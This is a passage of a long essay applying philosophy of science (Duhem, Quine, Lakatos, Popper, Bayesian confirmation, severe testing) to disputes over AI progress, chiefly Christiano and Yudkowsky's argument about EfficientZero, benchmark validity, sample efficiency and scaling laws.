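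### A fair objection or an excuse?

Byrnes said he had moved towards thinking that data efficiency wasn't exactly what he cared about, and that EfficientZero had done well on that measure without having the quality he wanted the measure to indicate. He admitted that this sounded like "special pleading / moving the goalposts". Another participant replied that EfficientZero had still reached superhuman data efficiency, even if it had done so by cheating.

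That answer is right about any theory that simply denied a program could learn these games in two hours. It is also right about Cotra's forecast, because she was forecasting the cost of computation, and EfficientZero's $3.50 already included the cost of all its imagined play. But Byrnes was using sample efficiency as a clue to how a system works. AlphaZero had played 40 million games against itself, and he would still want to know that number even if only a hundred of those games had been played on a real board.

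People can always object after an unwelcome result that the measure was wrong, and sometimes they are right. To tell whether the objection is fair, we can ask whether anyone raised it before the result, whether it leads to another prediction that could fail, and whether it would also discount results that favoured the theory.

Before EfficientZero existed, Cotra had written that a transformative model would need to learn many new skills, so the objection that EfficientZero trains a separate network for each game isn't an afterthought. It also leads to the prediction that a system of this kind will learn its twentieth game no faster than its first. But accepting the objection would mean discounting a good deal of evidence for the theory, because DQN also trained a separate network for each game, and OpenAI's Dota program started without an adult's experience. If comparing an inexperienced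 network with an adult is unfair, that applies to the earlier comparisons the network lost as well as to the ones it wins.

The objection about missing games is stronger. The set of games was fixed in 2019, and critics could predict that similar methods would keep failing where rewards are rare. EfficientZero's successor still did badly in some such games in 2024. Accepting the objection also leaves most of the older evidence standing, because earlier systems had needed hundreds of hours even for the easier games. But the objection only narrows the result, because EfficientZero still learned to play games with frequent rewards very quickly.

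Byrnes's objection came after the result, which counts against it, but he did say what he expected. He doubted that EfficientZero's method of planning one small step at a time would scale up to real-world tasks. A person can plan a trip to buy cucumbers as a single step, although it involves millions of muscle movements. DreamerV3 also predicts one step at a time, so its success in Minecraft is some evidence against him. He is at least consistent, because he counts AlphaZero's practice games in the same way. His objection seems to me a fair warning about comparisons with the brain, but it is a weak defence of a forecast about cost.

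### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer, because they want to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or ability. They call such a thing a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, meaning whether each benchmark measures what it is meant to. They searched about 46,000 papers for keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and gave the rest to 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers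 gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. Even so, the gaps are too large for disagreements between reviewers to explain.

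Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can handle large numbers. They also discuss GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics but a more doubtful measure of general logical reasoning. Atari 100k seems similar to me. It is a reasonable test of how quickly a program can learn a simple game with frequent rewards, but a much weaker test of whether a program learns as efficiently as a person.

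One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability a theory is about is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning, for which there are many benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If mathematics scores correlated as strongly with spelling scores as with each other, the benchmarks might only be measuring model size.

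The evidence that learning efficiency on Atari 100k carries over to other tasks is mixed. EfficientZero also learned three simulated control tasks from little experience, which suggests that its efficiency isn't peculiar to Atari. But when DeepMind added similar training losses to MuZero, they didn't improve its performance on unfamiliar robot-arm tasks. Nobody had tested EfficientZero on anything like the jobs in Cotra's forecast, so the main link between its score and her theory was that both involved learning quickly.

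### Sample efficiency in 2026

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the theory in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that AI has improved mainly because developers have used more and better data, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from it. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, although for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens the difference is 50,000-fold. He also says that companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, and that a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times during training.

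One common reply is that the brain is simply bigger than today's models, and larger models need less data. Patel answers this with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The loss is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is error that no model can remove, and the study put a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its old value without raising the total loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far too little to close the gap.

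The calculation is correct if the scaling law holds that far, but readers questioned whether loss is the right measure. People would be much worse than a language model at predicting the next token, so their 200 million tokens don't teach them to match a model's loss. A small reduction in loss might also make a model much quicker at learning new tasks. Atari 100k has the same problem, except that here the theory's defender relies on the convenient measure.

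Others said the comparison ignores what people bring to a task. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 hours, but only after sixteen years of seeing and moving around. If sights and sounds count as tokens, a child might have taken in as much data as a leading model. Patel puts the total at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, even including the senses, and points out that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent with much less data. He also argues that a trained model needs a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while an educated adult doesn't. One reader objected that they had seen no research supporting this.

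Byrnes joined this dispute too and quoted his own remark about AlphaZero from 2021, which was too old to be called an excuse invented for the latest result. He also made the driving example harder, claiming that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. His opponent gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero's successor, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. Trying this would be very expensive, but it would test the theory much better than another Atari score.

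Inefficient learning may not matter commercially. Patel notes that a developer pays to train a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. This weakens the argument that human-level AI is distant because models have poor sample efficiency, at least for common tasks that developers can train for directly. He thinks less predictable work is different, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

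Three months after his essay, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. That score depends on solving unfamiliar games in few actions, so Astra looks efficient if we count only its experience of the new games, and extremely inefficient if we also count its training. Cotra made this distinction in 2020, when she guessed that quick learning would come from a model that had already had long and costly training. Astra fits that guess better than EfficientZero does, though learning small puzzle games is still far from learning a job.

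## When a prediction fails, which assumption is at fault?

Christiano's theory doesn't mention Atari. He expects steady progress where many people are working on a problem. To conclude that nobody will suddenly beat MuZero by a wide margin at learning games from two hours of play, we have to add claims about MuZero, about the benchmark and about the people working on it. These are auxiliary assumptions: they aren't part of the theory, but the prediction doesn't follow without them. The argument that EfficientZero falsified the gradual-progress view therefore has this form:

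1. If the gradual-progress view and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, there will be no large jump on Atari 100k.
2. There was a large jump.
3. So the gradual-progress view is false, or at least one of the assumptions is.

The argument is valid, but we can accept its conclusion by giving up either the theory or an assumption. Yudkowsky blamed the theory and Christiano blamed the assumptions, and neither made a logical mistake.

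### Duhem and Quine

The French physicist Pierre Duhem first stated this difficulty in 1894. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, considers the claim novel for its time. Duhem developed it in a 1906 book, part of which is reprinted in English as *Physical Theory and Experiment*. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's followers also made assumptions about how water and glass attract or repel these projectiles. Together, the theory and these assumptions imply that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water.

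François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought it would settle whether light consists of projectiles. Duhem argued that it showed only that Newton's system contained at least one error, which might have been in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion. He thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch, and so has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body.

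Physicists do make up their minds, though, and Duhem thought they do so by using "good sense". Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years by repeatedly correcting it, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He could have continued without making a logical error, but Duhem thought that would have been unreasonable. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that each side in a long quarrel claims to have it. He also warned that vanity makes physicists too lenient towards their own theories and too harsh towards other people's.

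W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Duhem was writing about groups of hypotheses in physics, but Quine argued that we test the whole of science against experience, including mathematics and logic. No statement is safe from revision, but we can also keep any statement, whatever happens, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Someone could even dismiss an unwelcome observation as a hallucination.

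On Quine's view, a defender of gradual progress could insist that Ye and colleagues invented EfficientZero's scores and that everyone who has run the public code is part of the fraud. This is consistent, but nobody would believe it. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem never claimed that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Laudan, a critic of Quine, argues that claims of this kind are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. Duhem's more modest point is enough for the EfficientZero dispute. Christiano could blame an assumption without contradicting himself, but we still have to find out whether it was false.

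### The assumptions behind "no large jump"

Besides the accuracy of the scores and the size of the gain, the prediction depends on at least four assumptions: MuZero was the real previous best, DeepMind had tuned it for this test, many people were working on this measure, and we have defined the field neither too broadly nor too narrowly.

The easiest assumption to check was that MuZero had the previous best score, because the scores were public. Christiano looked them up within a day and found that SPR had it.

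A less certain assumption is that DeepMind had tuned MuZero for very small amounts of play. It was probably false, but the evidence is thin. Christiano thought DeepMind hadn't done this, and both MuZero's low score on the benchmark and the report from Beth Barnes's friend at DeepMind support him. But nobody in the discussion found out how much effort DeepMind had put into learning from little play.

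These two findings help Christiano less than they seem to, because both are about MuZero. If we compare EfficientZero with SPR instead, both assumptions are true, because SPR was the previous best system and its developers had designed it for this benchmark. EfficientZero still beat SPR by a wide margin. The prediction therefore fails in this comparison too, and Christiano's defence has to rest on how many people were working in the field and how we define the field.

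Nobody counted how many people were working on the benchmark, but only about half a dozen systems had appeared on it since 2019. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that this area was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He thought even fewer people were working on the simulated control tasks in EfficientZero's second test, since hardly anyone was trying to publish great results on tasks like balancing a pole.

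He also suggested a sign of neglect that doesn't require counting researchers. He estimated that combining two published methods would have beaten the previous best result by a good margin, even if neither improved the other. If nobody had yet taken such an obvious step, few people can have been trying hard. The test is sensible, but Christiano applied it only after EfficientZero had shown that the combination worked. The assumption that many people were working on the measure was probably false, though again nobody checked it thoroughly.

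The width of the field depends on where one draws the boundary. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, for example, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly busy field. A defender of the gradual-progress view could redraw the boundary after each leap until the successful team was almost alone inside it.

In response to this kind of criticism, Christiano defined a field by the task people care about. He would be surprised if a neglected technology quickly overtook the best existing one at a task that mattered to many people, even one as broad as making money. In important areas, he argued, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up.

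That answer rules out the most convenient way to redraw the boundary, but not every way. Few people cared about learning Atari games in two hours, but many cared about building AI that can learn from little experience, so the number of competitors depends on which of these we call the task. We can at least require the same boundary for counting people and measuring progress. If we count every reinforcement-learning researcher as a competitor, we should measure progress on something most of them were trying to improve, and most weren't trying to improve results on Atari 100k.

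### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced a similar choice twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the positions of the known planets. Either Newton's law was wrong or one of their assumptions was, such as the assumption that no other large planet was pulling on Uranus.

Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed an unseen planet existed and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, searched near the position Le Verrier had sent him. He found Neptune that night, within one degree of that position.

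In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and it was moving slightly faster than Newton's law allowed. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. As before, Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter was responsible, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies, this time between Mercury and the Sun. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it cross the Sun, and two astronomers reported sightings during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm any of them. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from his general theory of relativity without an extra planet, which showed that this time Newton's law was at fault.

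Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune and Vulcan. If anything, Vulcan was the more plausible suggestion when he made it, because the same kind of explanation had already succeeded with Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to argue that an assumption people add to protect a theory can also lead to a discovery. We therefore can't dismiss Christiano's explanation just because he produced it to protect his view.

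### Popper's rule and Lakatos's test

Popper knew that scientists could always protect a theory by changing an assumption, so in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the whole system easier to test. He rejected ad hoc rescues, which explain away a failed prediction without exposing the theory to any new test. Both of Le Verrier's suggestions satisfy this rule, since each gave astronomers something to look for. It would have been ad hoc to say, after decades of failed searches, that Vulcan was there but no instrument could ever detect it.

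Imre Lakatos, a philosopher and colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists rarely abandon a good theory after one failure and usually shouldn't. He proposed judging a series of changes to the theory instead. In a 1970 essay, he described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions they will change. The programme is progressive if the changes predict something new and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate what people have already observed. By this test, proposing an unseen planet beyond Uranus was a success, while proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction but nobody found the planet.

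Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, and he set no deadline, so its supporters could always ask for more time. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, Lakatos's standard didn't forbid anything. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's report on Mercury and Einstein's explanation.

In Christiano's case, the hard core is the claim that progress is mostly steady where many people are trying, and the protective belt includes his claim that DeepMind had not tried hard to learn Atari from little play. The claim about DeepMind was not ad hoc in Popper's sense, since somebody could test it by asking DeepMind. It also had consequences that Christiano hadn't checked. If it was true, we would expect people at DeepMind to say that they had been working on something else, and to find a substantial gain without much difficulty if they added a similar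 training loss to MuZero.

Both seem to have been right. Barnes's friend gave roughly the expected answer the next day, and Anand and colleagues at DeepMind had found such a gain when they added SPR's loss to MuZero. So Christiano's explanation passes Lakatos's test, but only modestly, because he had not named either result as a test beforehand, the friend's answer was second-hand, and the DeepMind paper mainly used other games and far more play.

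Christiano made a riskier claim in the same conversation. He said he would be surprised "for real" if the EfficientZero paper proved to be a crucial ingredient in making deep reinforcement learning work for robots. Much larger teams, at laboratories with over $100 million in funding, were working on that problem, and he was betting that a small outside group would not overtake them. This follows from his explanation of EfficientZero, that a small team could leap ahead because little money depended on the result. The prediction could have failed, but no breakthrough in robotics since then seems to have depended on EfficientZero.

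Yudkowsky protected his own view in a similar way. He said the software industry of 1980 to 2000 falsified every version of Christiano's model that he could make sense of, because small teams had often beaten big companies in those years. He granted that this had become much rarer, which looks like evidence for Christiano, but he attributed the change mainly to regulation. That may be true, but neither of them tested it. If regulation was the cause, small teams should have kept winning in the parts of the industry where regulation had changed least. Until someone checks, Yudkowsky's explanation is in a weaker position than Christiano's claim about DeepMind, which at least led to a question that Barnes could ask someone who worked there.

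### Dividing the blame

Lakatos's test can take years, and people usually want to know sooner how much to doubt the theory and how much to doubt the assumption. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to divide the blame between them.

Suppose we give a theory a probability of 0.70 and an auxiliary assumption a probability of 0.60, and treat the two as independent. If both are true, a particular result is impossible. Otherwise, it has a probability of 0.5. The result then occurs.

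| Theory | Assumption | Probability before | Probability of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| false | false | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

To get the last column, we divide each product by the total of all four, 0.29. The theory can now be true only if the assumption is false, so the theory's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.48. The assumption's probability falls more, from 0.60 to 0.31, because we were less sure of it to begin with.

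Now suppose we had checked the assumption beforehand and given it a probability of 0.95. The same result would reduce the theory's probability from 0.70 to 0.10, but the assumption's only from 0.95 to 0.85. It mattered so much whether DeepMind had tried because the same score could be a moderate setback for the theory or come close to refuting it.

A prediction that depends on many assumptions is a weaker test of a theory. If it needs four independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.90, the chance that all four are true is about 0.66, and a failed prediction reduces the theory's probability to about 0.45. If each assumption has a probability of 0.80, the theory's probability falls only to about 0.58.

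We may not know all the assumptions we are making. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to William Prout's 1815 suggestion that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight at nearly 36 times hydrogen's, but the difference from 36 was larger than the error they expected. Prout's supporters blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach gave his theory a probability of 0.90 and the reliability of the measurements a probability of 0.60. They assumed that the result was twice as likely if only the measurements were at fault as it was if the theory was false. Given the result, the probability of the theory falls only to 0.88, but the probability that the measurements are reliable falls to 0.07.

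Prout's supporters were partly right, but not for the reason they gave. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, and the chemists were measuring the average. They had assumed that all chlorine atoms weigh the same, which nobody at the time had a reason to list as an assumption.

### Strevens and his critics

Dorling's method needs a figure that is hard to estimate, the probability of the result if the theory is false. A theory can be false in many ways, and each might make the result more or less likely. In 2001 Michael Strevens, another philosopher, proposed considering only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from showing that the theory and the assumption can't both be true. If *T* is the theory and *A* is the assumption, his formula is

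new P(*T*) = P(*T*) × [1 − P(*A* given *T*)] / [1 − P(*T*) × P(*A* given *T*)]

With the first set of numbers, this is 0.70 × 0.40 / 0.58, or 0.48, as in the table. The two methods give the same answer because, in the table, the result is equally likely in all three cases that remain possible.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. We usually learn more from a real result than that two claims can't both be true. Suppose the result has a probability of 0.5 if the theory is true and the assumption false, but only 0.1 if the theory is false. The full calculation then raises the theory's probability from 0.70 to 0.82, even though its prediction failed, while Strevens's formula lowers it to 0.48.

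Strevens replied that they had misunderstood what the formula was for. He had meant it to isolate one part of the evidence's effect on the theory, and he accepted that the evidence could affect the theory in other ways. This defends the formula but limits its use, because deciding how much to believe a theory requires knowing the total effect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two methods and favors Dorling's.

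In the dispute over EfficientZero, Christiano asked for the probability of such a leap on Yudkowsky's view but didn't get it. Without that number, we can't carry out the full calculation for this case, and Strevens's formula can't supply it.

The gradual-progress view never makes a jump impossible, so the example needs another change to fit it. Christiano himself put the chance of big progress after a similar but failed effort by DeepMind at 10% to 20%. If we put 0.15 in the top row of the table instead of zero, the theory's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Even if the assumption has a probability of 0.95, the theory's probability falls only to 0.44, not 0.10. That is a substantial loss, but as Christiano said, it doesn't falsify the theory.

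### People who start with different beliefs

Two people can both use Dorling's method correctly and disagree more after seeing a result than they did before. Suppose both give the assumption that the field is crowded a probability of 0.60, but one gives the theory 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. They then see the result in the original example, which is impossible if the theory and the assumption are both true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

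| | Theory before | Theory after | Assumption before | Assumption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The supporter concludes that the field was almost certainly not crowded. The sceptic hardly changes their mind about the field and becomes more confident that the theory is false. They used to agree on the assumption about the field, but now they disagree on that as well as the theory. Both have followed the same rule, though an onlooker might accuse the supporter of making excuses.

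Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that Bayesian calculations don't settle which hypothesis to blame. She says scientists often do settle it, by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar approach in Popper's tradition, in which scientists judge how well each auxiliary assumption has held up in its own tests.

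Separate tests are especially useful here because the supporter and the sceptic now disagree about something they can investigate. They could learn from DeepMind's records how many people worked on learning Atari from little play in 2020, how long they spent on it and what they tried. If a large effort had failed, the supporter would have to give up the explanation and doubt the theory much more. If there had been almost no effort, the sceptic would have to accept that the leap had not really tested the theory. Barnes's message to her friend was a small, informal version of this test, and nobody in the discussion followed it up with a better one.

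## What would count as a falsifying prediction?

A prediction can count against a theory only if people can agree from the outcome that it failed. It therefore needs a date, a measure and the conditions under which it applies. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have had less to argue about if they had agreed in October 2021 on which results would count. A prediction should also be likely to fail if the theory is false, because otherwise its success is very weak evidence for the theory.

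In the invented chemistry benchmark, the best score had risen by four points a year to 52%. The prediction "AI will get better at chemistry" can never fail, because it has no deadline. "The best published score will be higher by 31 December" includes a date and a measure, but it is hardly better. The best score can't fall, so this prediction fails only if nobody improves on it by then. "The best score on 31 December, for models without internet access, will be between 54% and 58%" could easily fail, because the score could be below or above that range.

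The American psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1967 that his colleagues mostly made weak predictions, saying only that one group would score higher than another. Nearly everything about people is slightly related to everything else. Meehl later described 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota school students, and all 105 possible pairs had a statistically significant relationship. With enough subjects, a psychologist will almost always find some difference, and even a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of predicting its direction correctly. Larger samples therefore made psychological theories easier to confirm, whereas better instruments make theories in physics harder to confirm because physicists predict a specific number.

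Meehl's example was a theory of the weather. Nobody would be impressed if it correctly predicted rain at some point in April, or more rain in April than in May. Predicting rain on exactly seven days in April would be more interesting. Naming the seven days would be astonishing, because there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty.

Mayo calls a test severe if the claim would very probably have failed it had the claim been false. Suppose we claim that fewer than three benchmarks in ten jump in a given year. We pick one benchmark in advance and it doesn't jump. The claim passes, but even if the true rate were 30%, it would have had a 70% chance of passing. If we pick ten benchmarks and none of them jumps, the test is much more severe, because at a 30% rate the chance of that is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, assuming the benchmarks jump independently.

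By this standard, most ordinary years are a poor test of the gradual-progress view, because Yudkowsky expects mostly ordinary years too.

### Theories that give only probabilities

Strictly speaking, no result can refute a claim about probabilities, since even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. To get around this, Popper proposed that scientists treat a theory as forbidding any result it makes improbable enough. Scientists choose the threshold themselves. Researchers in many fields use 5%, a figure the statistician Ronald Fisher popularised in the 1920s, while particle physicists usually want odds of about one in 3.5 million before they announce a discovery.

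Suppose we apply the 5% rule to the claim that only one benchmark in ten jumps. We choose twenty benchmarks in advance and decide to reject the claim if five or more jump within a year. The table shows how often we would reject it for various true rates, again assuming that the benchmarks move independently.

| True rate of jumps | Chance that we reject the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (the claim is true) | 4% |
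| 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 40% | 95% |

The rule rarely rejects the claim by mistake, but if jumps are twice as common as the claim allows, we would miss that about two times out of three. A stricter threshold would reduce false rejections but increase missed errors.

We have to decide which outcomes would count against a theory before we see the results. Suppose a theory claims that each of twenty benchmarks has an independent 10% chance of a jump. If the claim is true, the most likely number of jumps is two, but the chance that any particular two benchmarks jump and the other eighteen don't is only about 0.15%. Someone who chose the criterion after seeing the results could therefore call almost any outcome too improbable for the theory to be true.

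Under the 5% rule, a single jump can't refute this claim, because its probability under the claim was 10%. EfficientZero isn't a refutation either, because Christiano put the chance of such a success at 10% to 20% even if DeepMind had tried and failed. A single result counts as a refutation under this rule only if its probability under the theory was below 5% and the theory's holder committed to that figure before seeing the result.

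Testing many benchmarks helps less than it appears from the table, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A much better language model may set records on a dozen tests in the week it is released, but those records are closer to one jump than to twelve separate ones.

### Scaling laws as predictions

Of the three theories of progress, the weak version of the scaling hypothesis comes closest to what Meehl wanted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin state it as a power law:

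loss = *a* × *C*ᵏ

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *a* and *k* are constants. Because *k* is negative, the loss falls as *C* rises. Reported values of *k* have ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 across tasks such as vision and language. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and its developer trains larger versions.

| Training computation | Loss if *k* = −0.07 | Loss if *k* = −0.35 |
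|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10× | 2.55 | 1.34 |
| 100× | 2.17 | 0.60 |
| 1,000× | 1.85 | 0.27 |

Halving the loss takes about 20,000 times as much computation with the first exponent and about seven times as much with the second. If we know only that *k* lies between these two values, almost any respectable improvement will fit the law. The law can be tested more severely when a developer estimates *a* and *k* from small models and then forecasts the loss of a large one. If the forecast is 2.55 and the measured loss is 2.75, something is wrong with the law or with the training run.

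Even the range needs to be definite. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the upper end of the exponent's range as −0.07 in one place and −0.1 in another, so an exponent of −0.08 would satisfy one version of the law and refute the other. OpenAI's 2020 study of language models, which they cite in support of scaling laws, put the exponent for computation at about −0.05, outside both ranges. Nobody treated this as a refutation, evidently because the curve had the right shape and the stated range only summarized earlier experiments.

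They also say that the law would be false if the loss stopped falling as computation increased. But many versions of the law, including the one from the Chinchilla study, include a constant for error that no model can remove, so the curve should eventually flatten even if the law is true. If a defender can choose this constant after the curve flattens, the test is unlikely to falsify the law.

OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-4, its 2023 language model. It estimated all three constants from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began. It reported that the final loss was very close to the forecast. OpenAI made and checked the forecast itself, using private data, but the forecast was numerical and could easily have been wrong.

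We can't tell from the equation what a model with a loss of 2.55 can do. But OpenAI also used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, so people can sometimes predict a useful skill. It admitted that other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that new abilities emerge as the loss falls, is also hard to test. Under the definition that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin adopt, an ability is emergent only if it appears sharply and nobody could easily have predicted when. A successful forecast would therefore show that the ability wasn't emergent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that supporters name exact abilities and choose several measures before training a larger model. This would make the claim testable, but supporters would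 have to stop treating unpredictability as part of it.

### Christiano's conditions

The gradual-progress view doesn't include an equation, and to get a probability from it we first need to know how fast the field has been moving and how many people are working in it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company suddenly produced really good machine translation in 2022, Christiano said he would have to find out how much work Google put into translation and how much money it made. He thought ten competent people could quite plausibly do much better than Google Translate, but he didn't expect an outsider to do so at Google's very low cost per word for widely spoken languages.

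His view also allows for a good deal of invention. He considered it normal for a few Google researchers who had been thinking about a model's design to halve its training time. He also doubted that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would be very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. If so, even a historic invention might not count against his view, because it is about how quality changes over time.

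Christiano gave some dated forecasts. He put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at a third. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would be operating in about half of the big American cities. Neither happened, which was 60% likely by his figures. Tesla was already selling a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, though, so people could still have argued about what the forecast meant. The outcome also hardly tests his theory, since Yudkowsky had not given different odds.

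Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge the view before transformative AI was obviously imminent. Christiano answered that big AI applications achieved by clever insights in uncrowded fields would do so. His example was a robotics breakthrough that depended on EfficientZero, an outcome he was betting against.

The robotics condition has not been met. According to *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, reinforcement learning still seemed to have little application in industrial robots as of early 2023, although EfficientZero held the Atari 100k record. DreamerV3's predecessor had taught a robot to walk in an hour. Since then, developers have mostly trained walking robots in simulators, which can run thousands of copies at once and so reduce the need to learn from little experience. For robot arms, they have relied heavily on large models that imitate human demonstrations. Neither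 approach depends on EfficientZero's combination of tree search and a consistency loss.

The broader condition is harder to check, because Christiano didn't say how big an application had to be or how few people had to be in the field, though he said that they should put numbers on both. Image generation may be the best candidate. In 2015 a few academics proposed diffusion, a method that produces a picture by removing noise step by step, and for several years hardly anyone used it. In 2020 three researchers at Berkeley showed that it could produce very good pictures. By the end of 2022 millions of people were using image generators based on it.

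Diffusion is a case of a clever idea from an almost empty field leading to a large application only if the field is diffusion itself rather than image generation, where many groups had been competing for years with other methods. Christiano defined fields by the task people care about, and by that definition the history fits his account quite well. Diffusion started out worse than its competitors, people noticed it, and OpenAI had invested in it and reported beating the older methods before it became a popular product. The main results were also public before he stated the condition in November 2021, so diffusion isn't a fair test of his prediction.

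DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, is a weaker candidate. In January 2025 it shocked investors by releasing a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier. But DeepSeek had thousands of processors, was working on the most crowded problem in AI, and caught up with the leader without surpassing it.

There has been no clear case of either condition in almost five years. This gives Christiano some support, but it wasn't a very severe test, because Yudkowsky's view allows an outsider to win at any time without making it likely in a particular five-year period. Nobody seems to have searched for exceptions systematically, either, so some may have gone unnoticed. A researcher could check by listing the fifty AI products with the highest revenue in 2026 and counting how many people had been working on each task, and on each method, two years before the decisive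 result.

### Why the sudden-progress view rarely yields a date

Yudkowsky found it hard to name a test of his view because he spreads his probability over many possible futures, so few outcomes would surprise him much. He argued that existing methods were probably good enough for excellent machine translation, but he set no deadline for that forecast, adding that "people can go on failing to notice this for arbitrarily long amounts of time".

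He used an analogy from evolution to explain why there might be no warning. An investor in fast animals who was free to copy any species would have spent millions of years studying cheetahs and falcons and ignoring human ancestors, because a slightly cleverer ape doesn't run any faster. Humans eventually travelled faster than cheetahs, but only once they were intelligent enough to build cars, and by then they already dominated the planet. Similarly, the line of research that leads to AGI might look unprofitable until very late.

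Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the most important use of an early AGI, which is to help with research. People trying to build better robots would want an AI that could do some of the design work long before it could do everything. He expected even mediocre versions to be extremely valuable for speeding up research and development, beginning years before AI transformed the world. The two views differ on whether this will happen, and people can observe whether it does. But an observer who sees AI doing useful research can't yet tell whether the transformation is years away or very close, so it may not be clear which view is right until the transformation happens.

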